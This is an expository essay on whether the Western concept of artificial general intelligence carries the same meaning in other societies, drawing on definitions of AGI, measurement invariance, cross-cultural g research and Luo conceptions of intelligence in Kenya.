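# Does the Western Idea of Artificial General Intelligence Hold in Other Societies?

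## What AGI means and how a meaning could fail to transfer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across most or all mental tasks. The term distinguishes such a system from "narrow" programs that do one job, such as playing chess. Researchers in America and Europe coined the term and wrote most of its well-known definitions, and people elsewhere encounter it already defined. Its meaning transfers if people in another society would apply the term to the same things, for the same reasons.

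The term is young. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested it as a book title without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to the short history in Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It caught on among researchers who felt that projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had made their field too narrow, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

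By 2026 the term AGI was in use outside research papers. On September 3 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. According to an account quoted in Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Two weeks later Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, judged that the meaning of AGI had shifted. By some older definitions it arrived years ago, and by others machines still lack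 essential faculties.

### The main families of definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known economic definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted it alongside the claim for Astra. The definition is appealing because economic value can be measured in money. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, raises two objections. Some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price, and a system might be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing, so its ability never shows up as economic value. The definition also has a problem transferring between countries. A care worker in one country is paid for what a daughter does unpaid in another, so the list of "economically valuable" tasks differs even where the tasks are the same.

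Morris and colleagues instead grade a system by how well it performs and how many kinds of task it can do. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles count only people who have the relevant skill, so English writing is compared with that of people literate and fluent in English. In September 2023, they placed ChatGPT at "Emerging".

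The paper criticises an earlier definition of Legg's for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?", but its own scheme does not fully answer either question. Scientific American pointed out that the scheme does not specify which tasks, or how many, would make a system general. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, go further. They list ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition (handling social information and responding suitably), and propose to compare machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They chose this level because real-world tasks draw on abilities that people usually sharpen at school. That is sensible, but it ties "human level" to schooling, and where most adults left school at twelve, only a minority would qualify for the sample.

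The third family is the most abstract. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took ten definitions by psychologists and other experts and looked for what they shared. They found an individual facing an environment, some goal, and the ability to learn what could not be known in advance. Intelligence, they concluded, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is a weighted sum:

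intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight.

Legg and Hutter concede that different cultures emphasise different mental abilities, which makes a truly objective comparison of people's test scores difficult, "perhaps impossible". The psychologist Anne Anastasi defines intelligence as the combination of abilities that a person needs to survive and advance within a particular culture. Legg and Hutter see no conflict with their own definition, since culture is part of the agent's environment. This makes their definition the same everywhere in theory, but no one can compute K exactly, so anyone who builds a real test has to decide whose environments to include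 and whose to leave out.

Another group of definitions borrows from intelligence testing. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that an AGI should match a well-educated adult on abilities mapped by Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which of these definitions is used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper from Mexico, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held under the performance family, was undecided under the economic family for lack of evidence about replaced labour, and was not supported under the other three. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show whether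 a model from late 2026 would meet each family's definition.

### Disagreement within America and Europe

There is no single Western idea of AGI against which to measure departures. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, disagrees and says a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

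Others reject the idea altogether. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She argued that different problems need different abilities and that some abilities work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Joanna Bryson, who teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, remembers the term as a pejorative used to dismiss colleagues' work on limited problems as frivolous.

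If an engineer in Shanghai and one in San Francisco mean different things by AGI, that is weak evidence of a difference between China and America, because two engineers in San Francisco may differ just as much. Showing a cultural difference requires evidence that the mix of views differs between the two places, and that the cause is culture rather than the engineers' employers or training.

### Intelligence as a thick concept

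*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes the most developed argument that AGI cannot be a neutral idea. It starts from a distinction in moral philosophy between "thin" and "thick" words. A thin word such as "good" evaluates a thing but says almost nothing about what it is like. A thick word such as "cruel" also describes, because calling an act cruel both condemns it and says roughly what happened. The paper argues that "intelligent" is a thick word, as "healthy" is, so calling behaviour intelligent both describes and praises it.

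Anyone who defines or measures a thick concept must decide which behaviours it covers, and including a behaviour means judging it worth having. They cannot make that decision by observation alone. Defining AGI involves the same problem because intelligence is a thick concept. AGI is also a technology that people propose to build, and deciding what is worth building is another question of values.

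The examples, which make up much of the paper, are more persuasive than its general argument. OpenAI's charter treats paid work as the work that counts. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks. By contrast, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test in which a machine would have to walk into an "average" American home and make coffee. Most tests examine one system working alone, but people solve many problems in groups, and a definition could apply to the group instead. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent reaches its goals but give it no credit for judging whether those goals are worth reaching. Someone who considers such judgment part of intelligence would want a machine that can object to its instructions.

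Calling a definition of AGI a mere convention does not seem to free it from value judgments. Morris and colleagues say they want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues seem right to answer that the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another, and that choosing between them requires already having a view about which risks matter most. Some critics go further, as in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

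However, a term can have a value-laden origin and still pick out one thing everywhere. The French revolutionaries who created the metre had political reasons for wanting a unit that belonged to no king or province, but people can use it without sharing those politics, and a metre is the same length in Lima and Lagos. "Weed" is different because it means a plant that somebody does not want. One gardener may pull up a plant that another grows to eat, and botany can't settle whether it is a weed.

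Whether AGI is more like the metre or more like "weed" depends on the definition. A fixed set of tests with a fixed pass mark is like the metre, because laboratories in Nairobi and London can run it on the same model and get the same result. The charter's "economically valuable work" is closer to "weed", because what counts depends on local wages and customs. Performance levels fall somewhere in between, since the score depends on which tasks the testers choose and which adults they recruit. Even a fixed test isn't enough for the meaning to transfer, because people in two countries could agree that a machine has passed and still disagree about whether passing is what they would call general intelligence.

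The thick-concept argument shows that every definition contains choices that reasonable people could make differently, but not that people in other societies do make them differently. Nearly all the rival definitions that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare come from American and European writers. Only evidence from other societies can show whether the disagreements also occur between societies.

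### Four ways transfer can fail

A meaning can go wrong at several points on its way from one society to another, and different evidence is needed for each.

Translating "AGI" may change its meaning. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) rendered it as 通用人工智能 in a report titled *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by year-end"). The first two characters, 通用, commonly mean "in general use" or "general-purpose", so a reader could take the phrase to mean AI that is useful for many tasks, with no suggestion that it matches a human mind. TMTPost also prints the English letters "AGI" beside the Chinese, which points readers who already know them to the English sense.

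Even when two languages have matching words for intelligence, the concept may cover different abilities. If people in a village call a boatbuilder intelligent for manual skill as much as for planning, then by their standard a program that passes every written exam but cannot hold a tool is not generally intelligent. It could be under the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, which don't require physical skill.

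People may also agree on what AGI is but value it differently as a goal. In its charter, OpenAI promises that machines which outperform humans at most paid work will benefit everyone. A government whose citizens depend on wages and have little or no unemployment insurance might accept that this is what AGI means and still see no reason to pursue it. Its reasons would be economic and institutional rather than cultural. If a survey asked only "Do you want AGI?", researchers could not tell from the answers which of these explanations applied.

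The last kind of failure concerns rules, because a law or safety procedure that refers to AGI depends on somebody having the power and skill to apply it. After Brockman's announcement, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, noted that the American review he cited is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. The institutions differed across the Atlantic even though the claim and the model were the same. For countries that import both the technology and the term, Aguilera Briones proposes "definitional sovereignty", a public body's capacity to contest, certify and revise a category that others wrote. A state without its own testers can copy a rule that AGI must have a licence, but it has to take a foreign company's word for whether the rule applies.

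### When two scores mean the same thing

Much of the evidence about other societies comes from comparing average scores on tests and questionnaires. These comparisons are valid only if the instrument works the same way in each group, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of a children's intelligence test, explains that a test should show a difference between people only if they differ in what it measures.

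The usual model of an answer is an equation:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as how warmly a person feels about AGI. The loading is how much the answer changes with the trait. The intercept is the expected score for someone with an average level of the trait, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains. The error is everything accidental that affects the answer, and it tends to cancel out over many people.

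Suppose researchers ask people in two countries to rate from 0 to 10 how much they would welcome AGI. They scale the underlying trait, warmth toward AGI, so that 0 is average and 1 is clearly above average. In country A the intercept is 5 and the loading is 2. The table shows what the average score in country B would be under four conditions.

| What is true of country B | Average score in A | Average score in B | What a careless reader concludes |
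|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same intercept, same loading | 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 | 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 | No difference, correctly |
| Same trait, lower intercept | 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 | B is cooler towards AGI, wrongly |
| Warmer trait, lower intercept | 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7 | No difference, wrongly |
| Same trait, weaker loading | 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 | 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 | B is cooler towards AGI, wrongly |

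An intercept can drop for mundane reasons, such as people in B avoiding the top of any scale out of modesty, or a translation that makes AGI sound like office software. A weak loading means that answers to the question are only weakly related to the trait in B, perhaps because respondents there have something else in mind.

Researchers test for these problems in steps. They first check whether the same questions reflect one trait in each group (configural invariance), then whether the loadings are equal (metric invariance), and then whether the intercepts are also equal (scalar invariance). According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which uses the European Social Survey, equal loadings allow researchers to compare relationships, such as whether age is related to enthusiasm in both countries. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

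That last step often fails. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, every scale passed the first two tests across Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. But when the researchers forced the intercepts to be equal, an index of how well the model fits the data fell by 0.023 to 0.061, more than the 0.01 they allowed. They warn readers to treat differences between the two groups' averages with caution. Without the test, readers could have taken those differences as a finding about Turkish and English speakers.

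When scores from two countries fail a test of comparability, the test does not show whether the cause is translation, schooling, habits of answering or a real difference in concepts. A set of puzzles may pass the test, working the same way in both countries, and still omit abilities that people in one of them consider central to intelligence.

### Two models of the self

Writers often use one theory to explain why societies might want different machines. In 1991 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama distinguished two ways of understanding oneself. In the independent model, a person is separate from others and acts from their own abilities, thoughts and goals. In the interdependent model, a person is connected to others, and relationships, roles and surroundings shape what they do. *Narcissism in independent and interdependent cultures* describes Western cultures as usually more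 independent and Eastern cultures as usually more interdependent.

Legg and Hutter's agent, which stands apart from its environment, receives signals from it and acts on it to reach a goal, looks like a mathematical version of the independent model of the self. People who see themselves differently may therefore imagine a different kind of intelligent machine. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the theory behind it is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Beyond the 'east–west' dichotomy* (2016) observes that research has relied too heavily on comparisons between North Americans and East Asians, and that the common questionnaires often fail to find the differences the theory predicts. Drawing on two large multinational surveys, the paper replaces the single contrast with seven dimensions. It reports that cultural groups were both independent and interdependent, each in its own way, and that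 the pattern varied with a country's economic development and religious heritage as well as its individualism.

One person can score high on both models, so they are not opposites. *Understanding stress from a cultural perspective* also cautions against treating them as fixed cultural traits, since the balance may change with the social setting. For example, someone may be very independent at work but put family first at home.

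Essentialism is the error of treating a culture as one fixed set of beliefs that all its members share. Phrases such as "the Japanese believe", "in African thought" and "the West" encourage it. Gopnik, Bach and Agüera y Arcas are all Western thinkers, for example, but they agree on little. A writer who credits a whole people with a wiser view of machines makes the same error as one who calls them backward, because both ignore differences within the group, such as those among its engineers, sceptics and teenagers. If students at a university in Beijing answer a question differently from students at one in California, the result applies only to those students in that year. To extend it to "Chinese culture", researchers would need more samples, covering other ages and regions, and would have to rule out the effects of income, recent news and the wording of the question.

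## A test-based definition of AGI and the culture inside it

A fixed set of tests with a fixed pass mark has the best chance of meaning the same thing everywhere. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed attempt to define AGI this way. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of mental tasks it can do and how well it does each. Most of its 33 authors work in North America or Europe, though several are at universities in Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea.

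The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists build this kind of theory by giving many people many mental tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating digits are also good at repeating words, but not especially good at rotating shapes, the first two tests go into one group. Psychologists find these groups with a statistical method called factor analysis. CHC theory arranges the results in layers, with narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom and broad ones such as reasoning and stored knowledge above them. The general factor, g, is at the top and reflects the tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on the others.

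Hendrycks and colleagues call this the most empirically validated model of human cognition and say it has shaped nearly all the major one-to-one intelligence tests since about 2000. But factor analysis can sort only the tests that somebody chose to give, so the model leaves out any ability that nobody tested, however much people value it.

The definition covers ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 points counts as AGI. It specifies tasks with examples instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand. It deliberately excludes physical skill. The table shows the two published profiles, for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, with a typical task for each ability.

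| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
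| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These totals are now out of date, because models have improved a great deal since. On an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, and newer models have since scored higher. No later score under the definition seems to have been published, and in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present it still listed only these two.

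At least one of GPT-5's zeros is probably out of date. It scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, which Hendrycks and colleagues relate to the interactive puzzles in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on those puzzles in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, also concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

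### Items that belong to one country

Three points depend on English spelling, punctuation and capitalization. Chinese, Arabic and Hindi have no capital letters, and a person can be very well educated in any of these languages and still score none of the three points.

The knowledge questions rely on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. To earn both points for history, a system needs the top mark in any two of four exams, which cover European, American, world and art history. It could therefore get full marks without knowing any American history. The sample questions cover the Ottoman Empire and the Benin Bronzes as well as the Congress of Vienna and Manifest Destiny, the 19th-century belief that the United States should spread across the continent. But an American exam board still decides which history to test and what earns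 the top mark.

Two more points are for "culture". The sample questions ask who the president of the United States is, whether the American economy has been in recession and what word comes next in "White Christmas". Hendrycks and colleagues label these examples "US-centric", list as a limitation that their examples in general are not "culturally agnostic", and suggest that other researchers adapt the tests to other languages and cultures.

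English usage and culture account for 5 of the test's 100 points, and history and letter recognition bring the openly local content to 8. That share is small, but AGI requires a score of 100, so missing any one point rules a system out. Under a literal reading, a system that scores 99 because it doesn't know American popular songs is not AGI. The only general knowledge point GPT-5 lost was for culture.

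If the tests were adapted, examiners in Ghana, Japan and the United States might each write their own culture questions. A system that had to pass all three versions would need to know more than almost any educated adult does, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't want a standard built from everyone's combined knowledge. If one version were enough, somebody would have to choose which. The least bad answer may be to let each country certify AGI by its own version, but then "AGI" would mean slightly different things in different places.

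A good score on the American version also doesn't establish what the system knows. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that validity is a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score, not of the test itself. Several descriptions of an ability can fit every question a system has answered but imply different results on questions it hasn't. For example, a perfect score on the sample questions fits both "knows popular culture" and "knows American popular culture", but only the first suggests that the system could answer a question about a Nigerian film.

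Other items depend much less on culture. One of the logic puzzles involves a Mr. Zhang and someone from Shanghai, but solving it takes no knowledge of China. The pattern puzzles need no language if the tester presents them as pictures, but their score still depends on a comparison group. A system earns the full 2 points on each version of these puzzles if it reaches the 90th percentile of "a human population", and 1 point if it reaches the 50th. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which population.

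### Speed and self-reliance

Speed is a different kind of cultural choice because it involves no local facts. A tenth of the score is for doing simple things fast, such as reacting to a signal, comparing two numbers or moving a pointer. GPT-5 earned 3 points out of 10, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that it often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. Someone who sees slow, careful thought as the mark of an intelligent person would not want to penalise a machine for it. The test includes speed because psychologists have long used timed tests and found that the scores correlate. That is a good reason to include speed in a description of human abilities, but not obviously a reason to require it of a machine.

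The treatment of memory reflects a similar choice. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system that looks up facts with a search tool is compensating for a weakness, and they call this a "capability contortion". In their favour, a system that forgets each conversation makes its user explain everything again, and a search engine doesn't fix that. But they are measuring what a mind can do without outside help, and people in most societies rely partly on knowing whom to ask.

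### Where social ability sits

Hendrycks and colleagues spread interpersonal skill across their ten abilities instead of making it a separate one. They put empathy under common sense, recognition of facial emotion under image captioning, and theory of mind under reasoning. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, is worth 2 points. In one example, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a shop, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by contrast, made social cognition one of their ten faculties.

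These items test whether a system understands people, not how it treats them. A con artist who knows exactly what each neighbour believes, and uses that to empty their bank accounts, would get full marks. The common sense section includes a benchmark of moral judgments, but a system passes it by predicting which acts people would condemn, and the con artist can do that too.

Some societies expect more than this. In Zimbabwe, people consider it socially intelligent to put the care of relatives before that of friends or strangers, according to Fradera (2018) in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal*. In Kenya and Zambia too, psychologists have recorded conceptions of intelligence that include responsibility towards others.

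Hendrycks and colleagues explain their equal weights as "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most in an AI system. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but they aren't neutral, because the result depends on how one divides the list. Memory appears three times, as working memory, storage and retrieval, so it gets 30 points. If they had made memory one ability and social conduct another, equal weights would have produced a very different test.

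### What happens if the weights change

A society might think schooling gets too much credit and responsibility towards others too little. Its examiners might keep the ten abilities but halve the weight of the three that depend most on school, which are general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. They would give the 15 points this frees to social responsibility, meaning how reliably a system meets its obligations to the people its actions affect. The system's score on this is s, which ranges from 0 if it never meets them to 1 if it always does.

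GPT-5 had 9 + 10 + 10 = 29 points on the three school abilities, which become 14.5. Its other seven abilities still give 28. So:

original total = 29 + 28 = 57

revised total = 14.5 + 28 + 15s = 42.5 + 15s

The total is 42.5 when s = 0 and 57.5 when s = 1. GPT-5 would need an s of about 0.97 to get back to its original score. The drop is large because GPT-5 had 29 of the 30 points available for school abilities but only 28 of the 70 available for everything else.

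A system with a perfect score on the original test is AGI by definition. On the revised test, it scores 85 + 15s. If it meets its obligations half the time, it scores 92.5 points and is not AGI in this society, though its abilities are the same. The two sets of examiners could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether AGI had been achieved.

The weights here are illustrative. No survey has shown that people anywhere would choose them, and there is no agreed way to measure s. The example also mixes two kinds of disagreement, since lowering the weight of mathematics changes how much an existing part of the test counts, while adding responsibility changes what the test covers. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for both, writing that other weightings "could be reasonable" and that their conception of intelligence is not exhaustive. They recommend reporting the whole profile alongside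 the total. A profile is easier to use across societies than a total because readers can apply their own weights to it.

### The case that intelligence is universal

One reply is that this matters little, because intelligence is a fact about the human mind and not a local opinion. If g appears in every society studied, a test of the abilities it links would have a claim to be universal.

The best evidence comes from *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019). The study gathered existing datasets, each with at least four mental tasks, from non-Western, non-industrialised countries. Most of the tasks were standard intelligence measures, as Fradera reports, but some came from studies of child development, and others suited local conditions, such as how willingly children handled unfamiliar toys after watching someone use them. Together, the datasets covered 97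 samples and 52,340 people from 31 countries.

Warne and Burningham ran a separate factor analysis on each of 97 samples and found a single factor in 71 of them, or 73%. The other 26 had more than one factor, so the researchers ran a second analysis on those factors. They found one general factor above the rest in 23 of these samples, bringing the total to 94 of 97. The second analysis didn't work in two of the remaining three samples, and the third had one general factor or several depending on the rule for counting factors. On average, the first factor explained 45.9% of the variation in scores, about the same as in Western samples.

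The study was designed as a fair attempt to disprove the idea that g is universal. Warne said in Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence* that the researchers deliberately looked for places where g would be least likely to appear if it were only a Western trait. They also registered their methods before seeing the data. Some of the datasets came from researchers who doubt that g is important, and nearly all of those datasets also showed g. The study's weaknesses are that the typical sample was small, with a median of 170 people, and that in nearly two-thirds of the samples all or most of the people were under 18.

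The result is strong evidence that people who do well on one such test tend to do well on others almost everywhere, not just in the West. Anyone who argues that general intelligence is purely a Western invention has to explain this pattern.

### Why a universal g does not make scores comparable

A figure like 45.9% needs less than it may seem to. In the simplest version of the calculation, where every pair of tests has the same correlation r and there are k tests, the first factor's share of the variation is:

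share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten tests that have moderate correlations of 0.4, the first factor explains (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10 = 46% of the variance. With four tests that have correlations of 0.8, it explains (1 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 85%. One of the samples closely resembled the second case, with a first factor that explained 86.3%. In 2019 notes on his own paper, posted on the web annotation service Hypothesis, Warne suspected that this was because the sample had only four measures, three of them written verbal tests. The share depends on which tests the researchers included as well as on the people who took them.

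The formula uses correlations and no averages. Suppose children in one country have never seen a multiple-choice sheet, and the unfamiliar format lowers each child's score by 10 points on every test. The gaps between the children stay the same, so the correlations don't change and g is just as strong. But the national average is 10 points lower for a reason that has nothing to do with ability. Finding g in two countries therefore doesn't justify comparing their scores. Warne and Burningham acknowledge that their study provides no information about levels of ability in different societies and that such comparisons need measurement invariance. In his notes, Warne called this "absolutely essential" to understanding the article.

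When researchers do check for invariance, the results are often poor, even within Europe. *Measurement invariance of a general cognitive performance measure across 27 European countries* examined a general score from a survey of older adults in those countries and Israel. The same item could be harder in one country than in another, and the items' relationship to the general score also varied between countries. The researchers advised against using the score to compare countries.

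*A cross-cultural comparison between South African and British students* examined bias in the Wechsler scale, the most widely used intelligence test for adults. The South African students spoke English as a second language, had gone to poor secondary schools and came from low-income homes. The differences between the groups on all the verbal subtests, most of the non-verbal ones and the speed subtests suggest that these did not measure the same thing in both groups. Pattern puzzles and the working-memory subtests that needed little language showed no sign of bias.

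These results support the suspicion that English usage, school knowledge and speed are the parts of the AGI test least suited to use in other cultures, while pattern puzzles may be among the best suited. They don't show that culture is the reason, because the two groups also differed in schooling, wealth and first language, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

Fradera points out that a general factor found in every sample need not be the same factor, though he thinks a shared factor is the obvious explanation. Psychologists also disagree about whether g is a single thing in the mind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* separates the statistical pattern, which almost nobody disputes, from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. The pattern could have other causes. Each test may draw on many small processes, some of which overlap with those used in any other test.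 Or abilities may help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from a textbook. Either would produce g in every country even if no single general ability existed.

### What people value and what tests find

Warne and Burningham respond to people who point to other societies' ideas of intelligence. They argue that believing a skill is part of intelligence doesn't make it so, just as widespread belief in elves and goblins doesn't show that elves and goblins exist. RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just a Western Concept* repeats the passage on the website of a company that sells IQ tests. Warne grants that intelligence may appear differently across cultures, with g underlying it in each.

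The argument works for the question of why test scores correlate. Surveys can't settle that, whether they are of villagers or of professors in Boston, and he accepts this when he applies the same point to Western beliefs. But the argument doesn't work for the question of what should count as AGI. Whether a machine must be responsible towards others before people call it generally intelligent depends on what they mean by the word and what they want from the machine, and factor analysis can't discover that. Even if everyone had the same g, people in one country could still care more about reliability than about vocabulary.

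The AGI definition doesn't depend on g. Hendrycks and colleagues use CHC theory as a checklist of abilities and add up the points, without calculating a general factor. They also warn that reasoning tests, which predict people's scores on other tests, may not do so for AI systems. So the 94 samples give some support to the idea that these abilities belong together in people, but they don't support giving each ability 10 points.

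### Whether g describes AI systems at all

In 2026 David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, an American research centre, tested that last doubt in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He treated AI models like people taking an intelligence test, with benchmarks as the questions. His data covered 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with many gaps. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Across the 19 models with scores on five main benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation, about twice the usual figure for people.

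Part of that is an effect of time, because later models generally do better than early ones on every benchmark, which makes any two benchmarks look related. When Krakauer removed this trend, the factor's share fell to 77%. Models also learn from much of the same text, and companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks, so a strong common factor may reflect how the industry works more than any general ability in the models.

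The factor also seems to have weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, then 80%, then 64% among models from September 2024 on, when companies began releasing systems that reason at length before answering. Krakauer takes this as a sign that AI is becoming more varied rather than converging on one general ability. But the last figure comes from only four models, so the evidence for a decline is suggestive at best, and his data include no models from 2026.

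Even a very strong g among AI models would not show how close any of them is to AGI. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so its total is at least as high under any set of weights, and higher under almost all of them. GPT-5 would still be ahead with social responsibility added as above, scoring at least 42.5 to GPT-4's 33 at most. Examiners in Accra and Boston could therefore weight the abilities quite differently and still agree about which model was better, but not about how far it was from AGI. In 2025, GPT-5 would have scored 100% if all the weight were on mathematics and zero if it were all on storing new memories.

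## What counts as intelligence in Kenya and Zambia

Researchers in Kenya and Zambia have asked people what makes a child intelligent. The answers often included responsibility towards others, as in the invented example of examiners who gave social responsibility 15 points. These studies provide some of the evidence that the thick-concept argument lacked about what people outside America and Europe count as intelligence. It is harder to say what follows for machines, because the studies were about children.

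### Four Luo words

The Luo live in western Kenya and speak Dholuo. In *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001) found that people in one village expressed the idea of intelligence mainly through four words: *rieko* (knowledge and skills), *luoro* (respect), *winjo* (an understanding of how to handle real-life problems) and *paro* (initiative). These translations come from the American psychologist Robert Sternberg, who worked on the study and summarised it in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* (2002).

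The researchers asked teachers, adults and other children to rate the village's children on these qualities. Not every rater knew every child, and the usual numbered rating scales were unsuitable, so the researchers devised a new way to analyse the answers. They then compared the ratings with the children's scores on conventional ability tests and their school results in English and mathematics.

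The four qualities seemed to form two groups, which Grigorenko and colleagues call cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. Of the four qualities, only *rieko* correlated with the tests and school results, and of the two groups, only cognitive competence did. The tests alone would therefore not have measured most of what the villagers meant by intelligence.

The same result is also evidence that *rieko* overlaps in meaning with the idea of intelligence behind the tests. Some of the children villagers said had *rieko* were ones the test designers would also have picked. The social qualities formed a separate group, as an English speaker might expect. The Luo conception of intelligence is broader than the one behind the tests, but it still distinguishes knowledge from respect.

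### Children who know their medicines

In Usenge, a village near Kisumu, the same research group tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 on a skill that villagers valued and schools didn't teach (Sternberg, 2001, *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*). The children had to identify herbal medicines and say where they came from, what they treated and how much to take. Most children there have parasitic infections at any given time, and they used this knowledge about once a week on average to treat themselves or others.

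The children also took three conventional tests: Raven's matrices, which are pattern puzzles, and vocabulary tests in English and Dholuo. The researchers expected scores on the herbal test to be unrelated to scores on the others. That was true of the puzzles, but children who knew more about medicines tended to know fewer words, and this negative correlation was statistically significant. It remained after the researchers adjusted for family wealth and status.

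Sternberg thinks the likely reason is how children spend their time. Most leave school before finishing, then farm or do other work that makes little use of schooling, so many families put more effort into teaching local knowledge. A child who spends more time on one kind of learning has less for the other. This explanation rests on what the team's anthropologists saw in the village, and the study didn't test it directly. It also fits the results for English vocabulary better than those for Dholuo, since the children speak Dholuo at home.

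In a sample of 85, any correlation stronger than about 0.21 in either direction is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but two tests with a correlation of 0.21 share less than 5% of their variation. A sample of this size also can't distinguish a true correlation of zero from a weak positive one.

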